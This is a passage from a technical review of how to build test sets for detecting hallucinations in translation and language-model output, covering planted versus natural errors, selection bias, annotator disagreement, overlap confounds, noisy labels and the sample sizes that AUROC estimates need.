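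The team scored each corrupted sentence by feeding it to NLLB with the Sinhala source and adding up the log-probabilities of its tokens. This score had an AUROC of 0.880, above the 0.57 to 0.78 that Villani and colleagues found for perplexity on Llama-3-8B and GPT-4o-mini. A classifier trained to mark wrong words, using the source and the translation, reached 0.972. When the team tuned a combination of signals, log-probability received a weight of zero.

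Two details suggest that 0.880 is an overestimate. The NLLB model that scored the errors also generated some of them, and it sampled those at a temperature of 1.5. At that setting, a word that is normally 70 times less likely than the most likely word becomes only 17 times less likely. The sampled errors therefore include words that NLLB would rarely choose at its normal setting, and it gives those words low probabilities when it scores them.

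In a control experiment, a classifier trained on the English sentences without the Sinhala source still had an AUROC of 0.850. Many of the planted errors must therefore look odd as English, and a low log-probability may reflect that oddness more than any conflict with the source.

Obeysekara and Jayatilleke also ran eight translation systems normally. For the smaller of two NLLB models, their classifier flagged 51 of 1,485 translations. Only 28 of those (55%) were among the 30% with the lowest log-probability. If log-probability separated these translations as well as it separated planted errors, it would have caught about 87% at that threshold, assuming the scores follow bell curves of equal width. Sentence length may account for some of the overlap, because longer sentences have lower summed log-probabilities and more words to flag. Nobody checked the flagged translations by hand, so some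 are false alarms, which would also lower the overlap. Obeysekara and Jayatilleke conclude that, for strong systems, the remaining flags mostly fall on translations the model was confident about.

### Words the model would never have written

Under greedy decoding, a model writes a wrong word only if it assigns that word the highest probability. Planted words are instead picked from a list by researchers or their software, so the tested model may assign them a probability near zero.

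Take the 40-token sentence again, with a probability of 0.98 for each correct token, and put a wrong number in it:

| The number | Its probability | $-\log p$ of the number | Mean $-\log p$ of the sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 0.98 | 0.02 | 0.020 |
| Wrong, planted | 0.001 | 6.91 | 0.192 |
| Wrong, the model's own unsure choice | 0.60 | 0.51 | 0.032 |
| Wrong, the model's own confident choice | 0.98 | 0.02 | 0.020 |

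A threshold of 2 nats on a single token catches the planted number easily and misses both natural errors. On a test set of only such planted numbers, the detector would have perfect recall, because the model was unlikely to generate any of them. That result wouldn't show whether the detector can catch wrong numbers that the model generates itself.

Planting errors can make entropy look like a worse detector than it is. If the model was nearly certain of the correct number, a wrong number planted there gets a low log-probability, but the entropy at that position is low whichever number is planted. A test set of planted errors can therefore exaggerate how well log-probability works and hide any ability entropy has to detect natural errors.

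How errors are planted can also determine the results for detectors that don't use probabilities. *The Semantic Illusion* (2025) tested an embedding-based detector. It raised no false alarms on a dataset whose wrong answers came from other questions, because those answers were obviously off topic. On HaluEval, where ChatGPT wrote plausible wrong answers, it flagged every correct answer too. The paper calls the HaluEval errors "real", but Belikova and Rykov class them as synthetic because HaluEval's creators deliberately generated and selected them, so the contrast is between crude and subtle planting.

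Researchers can reduce the bias by recording the probability that the tested model gives each planted word and reporting results separately for high-probability words. This would exclude the easy cases from those results, but it wouldn't reproduce cases where the model gives the wrong word a higher probability than the right one. Researchers therefore also need human-labeled natural errors to support claims about confident fabrication.

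## What a labelled test set must contain

A fair test of decoder confidence requires errors that the tested model made itself. For each output, researchers need the text, the probabilities the model computed while generating it, and human labels marking the wrong words. Few published datasets have all three. Some that come closest are machine translation datasets.

### The model's own words and probabilities

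*HalOmi* (Dale, Voita and colleagues, 2023) sets out four conditions for testing detectors of translation errors: the translations should cover many languages, and they should come from models that are working normally, publicly available, and of more than one type. Its dataset meets all but the last, because every translation comes from one open model, NLLB-200. The paper also compares natural errors with errors from a deliberately disrupted model and finds that conclusions about detectors are unlikely to carry over from one kind to the other, and the same caution applies to planted errors.

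The public model matters because anyone can run a translation back through it and recover the probability of every token. With a hosted model, this may be impossible a year later. Google, for example, has already retired the Gemini version that rebuilt the BBC articles. Researchers should therefore save the probabilities during generation, including those of the alternative tokens, along with the prompt and the decoding settings.

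Annotators should mark the exact words that are wrong, because the best detector for whole sentences may not be the best for words. In Dale and colleagues' tests, mean log-probability was the most consistent of the established signals for finding sentences with hallucinations, but a measure of how much each word depended on the source text was better at finding the hallucinated words. In widely used languages, it also helped to subtract a word's log-probability with an empty source from its log-probability with the real source, which is the same comparison as image gain and evidence gain.

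Marking the wrong words also lets researchers measure the model's confidence at the error. If a wrong surname has three tokens with probabilities of 0.30, 0.99 and 0.99, the average of 0.76 hides the model's low confidence in the first token. The lowest probability in the marked span is therefore a better measure than the average. Researchers can then report recall separately for errors whose lowest probability is below 0.5, between 0.5 and 0.9, and above 0.9.

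The label should also give the type of error. Errors in names, numbers and negations need separate counts, and so do errors of scope, which change what a word such as "all" or "only" applies to. "Only adults should take two tablets" and "Adults should take only two tablets" contain the same words, so a comparison that ignores word order shows no difference.

### Natural errors in translation

Guerreiro, Voita and Martins (2022), in *Looking for a Needle in a Haystack*, trained a German–English translation model on two thirds of a standard corpus and used it to translate the rest, about 1.3 million sentences after cleaning. Professional translators then labelled 3,415 of the translations. They judged 2,048 correct, found ordinary errors in 1,073, and classed 294 as hallucinations, meaning output detached from the source. Some of the hallucinations were repetition loops, but others were fluent.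 For example, the model translated a German sentence about mobile phones as "The staff were very friendly and helpful."

Mean log-probability detected more of these hallucinations than any other method that works without a reference translation. It did about as well as COMET, a quality score that requires one. In a sample of 200 translations with very low log-probability, 67% had an error of some kind.

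This is a good result for decoder confidence, but it concerns gross errors. Guerreiro and colleagues count a wrong name or date as an ordinary error because the output is still a translation of the source, though an incorrect one. The reference-free heuristic that best detected ordinary errors was a classifier trained on planted word replacements, and it was one of the worst at detecting hallucinations.

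Dale and colleagues' annotators similarly treat a wrong word as a mistranslation if it belongs to the same category of meaning as a word in the source, so "50 mg" in place of "15 mg" is not a hallucination. The severity levels are also based on the number of words rather than the consequences, so an invented "not" would fall into the mildest category, which covers one or two words. One translation they list as a missed hallucination has "House of Representatives" where the English source has only "House", although the addition is true and harmless.

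Both corpora are therefore useful for studying natural errors with recoverable probabilities, but neither set of hallucination labels directly tests small changes to a fact. However, Guerreiro and colleagues' translators also flagged wrong names, so researchers could reuse those labels to test log-probability on name errors alone.

### When the detector picks the examples

Errors are rare in good translations, so both teams used detectors to decide what to label. Guerreiro and colleagues took the 250 translations that each method ranked worst, then drew another 250 from roughly the worst 0.4%. Dale and colleagues combined a random sample with translations that several detectors rated as suspicious. Both teams used log-probability as one of the scores for selecting examples.

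This procedure can make a detector look much better than it is. Take an invented collection of 100,000 translations with 200 errors, and two detectors that each flag their most suspicious examples:

| | Errors flagged | True recall | Recall among labelled errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decoder confidence | 80 | 40% | 89% |
| A second detector | 30 | 15% | 33% |

If a set of translations contains 200 errors, decoder confidence might flag 80 of them and a second detector 30, with 20 flagged by both. Annotators who check only the flagged translations would then find 90 errors. Decoder confidence flagged 80 of those 90, so its recall would appear to be 89%, although its true recall is 40%. Annotators would never see the other 110 errors, which probably include the confident fabrications.

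The same selection also makes correct translations with low confidence much more common in such a dataset than in ordinary output, which raises the false-alarm rate and can lower the AUROC. The two effects shift the score in opposite directions, so nobody can tell from the labelled examples alone whether a published score is too high or too low.

In *SemEval-2024 Task 6*, Mickus, Zosa and colleagues (2024) raise a related objection to Guerreiro and colleagues' corpus. They argue that a tool for checking output must also avoid flagging good output, and that a corpus drawn only from the lowest-scoring translations tests this poorly.

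A random sample avoids the problem. If it would contain too few errors, researchers can sample some outputs more heavily, provided every output has a known, nonzero chance of selection. They then weight each example by one divided by that chance, so a confident error from a group where they labelled one output in 100 counts as 100 errors. The estimate is unbiased, but a few such errors can change it greatly, so the confident group still needs many labels.

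### Shared tasks and split votes

Mickus and colleagues organised SHROOM, a shared task in which research teams competed on a published dataset of 4,000 outputs from systems that translate, paraphrase or define words. Five annotators judged whether the reference supported all the information in each output. For half of the competition, teams had access to the models' weights, so they could have computed token probabilities.

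The organisers wanted fluent outputs and used perplexity to select some of the translations. If that perplexity came from the translation model, the filter removed many of the outputs that a confidence score would have flagged. A poor result for perplexity on those examples would then be weak evidence of how well it works on unfiltered text. For some of the paraphrases, the organisers also pushed the model to write longer outputs to provoke hallucinations, so not all of the errors arose in normal use.

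Annotators split three to two on about 30% of the outputs, and the majority label is unreliable for these. If 60% of all possible annotators would call an output a hallucination, a random group of five will reach the opposite verdict 32% of the time. The best system in the competition classified 84.7% of outputs correctly, about the same as a system that got every clear case right and guessed on the split ones.

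The teams' best accuracy was lower on the half with model access (81.3%) than on the half without it (84.7%). The two halves contain different examples, and few teams tried to analyse the models' internals, so the comparison does not test decoder confidence.

In the 2025 edition, Mu-SHROOM, teams mark the hallucinated words in output from general-purpose language models in 14 languages. Marking words is closer to what a test of confident fabrication requires, but the organisers report high disagreement among annotators over which words to mark. *Overview of SHROOM-Visions 2026* (Vazquez, Sinha and colleagues, 2026) extends the series to vision-language models, with data in English, French, Italian and Chinese.

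People seem to agree least about subtle errors. In Guerreiro and colleagues' corpus, two translators agreed almost perfectly on fully detached hallucinations (kappa 0.89) but only moderately on wrong names (kappa 0.42). A test set should therefore keep each annotator's labels. Researchers can then report results separately for the examples annotators agree on, and see whether a detector fails on clear errors or only on disputed ones.

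### Matching the wording of right and wrong outputs

Even accurate labels can give a misleading result if the right and wrong outputs also differ in some other way. Frias (2026), in *Similarity Gates Approve Reversals*, shows how large this effect can be for embedding similarity. He examined software that treats two texts as equivalent if the cosine similarity of their embeddings is above a fixed threshold. Developers use such checks to remove duplicate documents, reuse stored answers, grade answers, and confirm that an AI agent's rewritten instruction still means the same thing.

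One system in use raised an alarm if the similarity fell below 0.60. Frias gave it 56 rewritten instructions with changed meanings, and it missed all of them. The lowest similarity was 0.832, well above the threshold. One rewrite replaced "Withhold the study drug" with "Administer the study drug" and scored 0.9608. The system's scores were worst at ranking changed quantities and weakened obligations, such as "should" for "must", and somewhat better at ranking negations.

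Frias traces the problem to how people write. Reversing an instruction usually means changing a word or two, while restating it faithfully can replace nearly all the words. He measures overlap as the number of distinct words two texts share, divided by the number of distinct words in the two combined. In his examples, overlap with the original averaged 0.715 for reversals and 0.062 for full restatements.

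A simple model shows why this matters. Let a similarity score add $a$ points if two texts have the same meaning, plus $b$ times their word overlap $o$:

$$s = a \cdot \text{same} + b \cdot o$$

A test that compares faithful restatements with reversals measures the difference

$$(a + 0.062\,b) - 0.715\,b = a - 0.653\,b$$

If $b$ is more than about 1.5 times $a$, reversals score higher than restatements, even though the score responds to meaning. The comparison mixes the two effects, and adding more examples will not separate them.

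Separating them takes four groups, which combine same or changed meaning with high or low overlap. These invented variants all start from "The board approved the merger on Monday":

| | High overlap | Low overlap |
|---|---|---|
| Same meaning | The board backed the merger on Monday. (0.71) | Directors gave the deal their backing at the start of the week. (0.07) |
| Changed meaning | The board rejected the merger on Monday. (0.71) | Directors turned the deal down at the start of the week. (0.07) |

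The difference between the rows is $a$ because the overlap is equal within each column, and the difference between the columns depends only on $b$ because the meaning is equal within each row. The left column tests whether a detector detects a small change in wording that alters the meaning. The right column tests whether it accepts a rewording that keeps the meaning and still flags a reversed meaning expressed in new words.

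Frias built 80 such pairs and tested nine configurations of embedding models on two tasks. When he compared only close reversals with distant restatements, the AUROC was exactly 0 in 13 of the 18 combinations and at most 0.04 in the rest, so the ranking was almost perfectly backwards. With all four groups and overlap held constant, the AUROC ranged from 0.44 to 0.815. The deployed system stayed near chance, at 0.535 and 0.440, but the two strongest models reached 0.79 to 0.90 at telling reversals from paraphrases with high overlap. A developer who ran only the unmatched test would have rejected those models as useless.

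A good ranking still did not give a usable threshold, because the best cut-off differed between high-overlap and low-overlap pairs by a median of 0.264 in cosine similarity. Frias also tried to repair the check by combining similarity with word overlap. He fitted the repair on the four-group pairs and tested it on two other sets of rewritten instructions. It scored 0.750 on his project's own set but 0.533 on a separately written one (chance is 0.5). A test set therefore also needs examples from a source that was not used to build the detector.

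The audit has only ten pairs in each group for each task, one model generated the pairs, and a single annotator labelled them, so the exact AUROCs are uncertain. The problem with the unmatched comparison comes from the difference in overlap, so it doesn't depend on those figures.

Frias tested embeddings, not decoder confidence, but confidence probably depends on wording too. A model often has one obvious next word when it copies a phrase from its source, and many when it rephrases. Confidence may therefore appear to detect errors worse than chance on a test set where the wrong outputs are near-copies of the source and the correct ones are free paraphrases. If the correct outputs stay close to the source and the wrong ones are detached from it, confidence may appear to be an excellent detector and still miss a changed digit.

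Researchers can't produce natural errors on demand, but they can sort a model's outputs into the four groups after labelling. For summaries and rebuilt text, they can measure overlap with the source. For translations, they need a reference in the same language as the output. They can then compute the AUROC within each level of overlap and report both figures.

### Labels that favour one detector

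Labelling thousands of outputs by hand is slow, so many studies use automatic labels. A common method marks an answer as wrong if its ROUGE-L score against the reference is below a threshold such as 0.3. Two invented answers show how this can fail:

- The reference is "Portugal" and the model writes "Fado is the national music of Portugal". One of seven words matches, so the score is 0.25 and a correct answer counts as an error.
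- The reference is "15 October 1998" and the model writes "25 October 1998". Two of three words match, so the score is 0.67 and a wrong date counts as correct.

*The Illusion of Progress* (2025) tested this rule on 200 answers by Mistral-7B, with three human annotators per answer. Of the answers that ROUGE-L marked as wrong, only 40% were wrong according to the annotators. Of those that GPT-4o-mini marked as wrong, 74% were. The researchers deliberately included many answers on which the two methods disagreed, so neither percentage applies to ordinary answers.

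The choice of labels can greatly change perplexity's AUROC. On Natural Questions, perplexity from the Mistral model had an AUROC of 0.852 with ROUGE-L labels and 0.584 with labels from the model judge. The paper calls this a 45.9% drop because it divides by the lower score, but relative to the original score the drop is 31%. Semantic entropy fell less, from 0.836 to 0.729. For a Llama model, perplexity's AUROC barely changed on the same questions and rose from 0.733 to 0.789 on TriviaQA. Word-overlap labels such as ROUGE-L therefore don't inflate every result, so a single correction factor can't fix the results of older studies.

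Santilli, Goliński and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models*, explain when bad labels do the most damage. If labelling mistakes have nothing to do with the detector's score, they pull the AUROC towards 0.5 and don't favour any method. Let $\alpha$ be the share of labelled errors that are actually correct, and $\beta$ the share of outputs labelled correct that actually contain an error. If mistakes are random within each class, a true AUROC of $A$ becomes

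$$A_{\text{measured}} = 0.5 + (1 - \alpha - \beta)(A - 0.5)$$

When errors are rare, $\alpha$ is hard to keep low. Suppose 100 of 10,000 outputs are errors, and annotators find 90 of them but also mark 1% of the correct outputs as wrong. The labelled errors then include 99 false ones and 90 real ones, so $\alpha$ is 52% and $\beta$ is about 0.1%. A detector with a true AUROC of 0.80 would have a measured AUROC of only 0.64. Checking all 189 labelled errors a second time would remove most of this distortion with little extra work.

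Labelling mistakes that depend on the same feature as a detector's score are worse, because they can make one detector look better than another. Answer length is the main example. A detector based on the probability of a whole answer tends to rate long answers as risky, and ROUGE-L tends to give them low scores. If the labels marked every answer above a certain length as wrong and all others as right, a detector that only counted words would have an AUROC of 1.0, whether or not the answers were true.

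Santilli and colleagues tested eight detectors with seven labelling methods, on four models and four datasets. The ranking of the detectors depended on the labelling method. Counting tokens or characters was competitive when labels were based on word overlap or embedding similarity, but ranked last when model judges assigned the labels. Of the labelling methods, model judges agreed most closely with human annotators on 450 answers.

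*The Illusion of Progress* found length more useful. Even with labels from a model judge, the average length of several sampled answers had a mean AUROC of 0.713 for Mistral, compared with 0.635 for perplexity and 0.732 for semantic entropy. For Llama, perplexity did better than length, at 0.784 against 0.721. Wrong answers may really be longer for some models and prompts, which would make length a legitimate warning sign. Either way, a study should report how well length alone performs, because a detector that can't beat it isn't worth the extra computation.

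Length may not explain the whole drop in perplexity's score for Mistral. The paper reports a correlation of −0.42 between perplexity and length for that model, so longer answers tended to have lower perplexity and be rated safer. If the same was true in the test with the large drop, the length bias in ROUGE-L should have lowered perplexity's score instead of raising it. Something else that affects both perplexity and the labels, such as the format of the answer, may be responsible.

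Model judges have biases. Santilli and colleagues warn against using the same model as the judge and as part of the detector, because the two may make the same mistakes. They recommend checking a judge against human labels before using it on a new task. For confident fabrication, that check should include answers with small changes to names and numbers, since a judge that misses these errors would label those answers correct. The test set also needs to record the instructions given to the tested model, because Kim and colleagues' group of persistent errors shrank from 36% to 4% once a prompt allowed "I don't know".

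### How many errors are enough

The precision of an AUROC depends mostly on the rarer class, which is usually the errors. The Hanley–McNeil formula, published in 1982, gives an approximate standard error for an AUROC of $A$ with $n_1$ wrong and $n_0$ correct outputs:

$$\mathrm{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{A(1-A) + (n_1 - 1)(Q_1 - A^2) + (n_0 - 1)(Q_2 - A^2)}{n_1 n_0}}$$

$$Q_1 = \frac{A}{2-A}, \qquad Q_2 = \frac{2A^2}{1+A}$$

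Here $Q_1$ approximates the probability that two random wrong outputs both rank as riskier than a random correct one. $Q_2$ approximates the probability that one wrong output ranks as riskier than two correct ones. For an AUROC of 0.80, $Q_1$ is 0.667 and $Q_2$ is 0.711, which gives these results:

| Wrong outputs | Correct outputs | Standard error | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 990 | 0.085 | 0.63 to 0.97 |
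| 50 | 950 | 0.038 | 0.73 to 0.87 |
| 200 | 800 | 0.020 | 0.76 to 0.84 |
| 200 | 19,800 | 0.019 | 0.76 to 0.84 |

The last two rows have almost the same standard error, although one has about 25 times as many correct outputs. When correct outputs are plentiful, the standard error at this AUROC is roughly $0.27/\sqrt{n_1}$, so halving it takes four times as many incorrect outputs.

This makes results for single translation directions in Dale and colleagues' dataset very uncertain. *OTTAWA* (2024), which reuses the data, reports 2,865 translations, with 145 to 197 per direction. At least 3% of the translations in every direction contain hallucinations, but 3% of 160 is only about five. With five errors, an AUROC of 0.80 has a standard error of 0.12, so detector rankings for a single direction may be mostly noise where hallucinations are that rare. Averages over all 18 directions are more reliable.

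If 1% of outputs contain an error, finding 200 natural errors means labelling about 20,000 outputs. At one minute each, that takes a single annotator more than 330 hours, and second opinions add to the total. Even with 200 errors, small differences between detectors are hard to establish. A lead of 0.02 is about one standard error of either detector's score, although testing both on the same outputs makes the comparison somewhat more precise.

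Separate results for confident errors require more data. If one fifth of the 200 errors are confident, only 40 are available for the most important test. If the detector ranks these at chance, its AUROC has a standard error of about 0.046, giving an interval of 0.41 to 0.59. That is enough to show that the detector does badly on confident errors as a group, but dividing the 40 evenly among names, numbers, negations and scope leaves ten of each. If the detector catches five of ten, its true recall could easily be anywhere from 20% to 80%. Collecting 200 confident errors at the same rates would take about 100,000 labelled outputs.

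Searching first among low-confidence outputs doesn't reduce the number of labels needed to find confident errors. Suppose 100,000 outputs contain 1,000 errors, with 800 among the 5,000 least confident outputs and 200 among the other 95,000. To find 100 errors, annotators would need about 625 labels in the low-confidence group and about 47,500 in the high-confidence group.

Tasks with an exact original are easier to label. When a model rebuilds BBC articles from half their text, 100 articles should yield about 120 errors, so collecting 200 errors would take about 170 articles. The model makes these errors itself, and comparing its output with the original can find them however confident it was. But deleting half the text encourages errors, so the share made with confidence could be quite different in ordinary summaries or transcripts. HALAS can be used to check natural errors. It includes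 858 Whisper transcripts with hallucinations, and anyone with the audio and the open model can recover the probability of every word.
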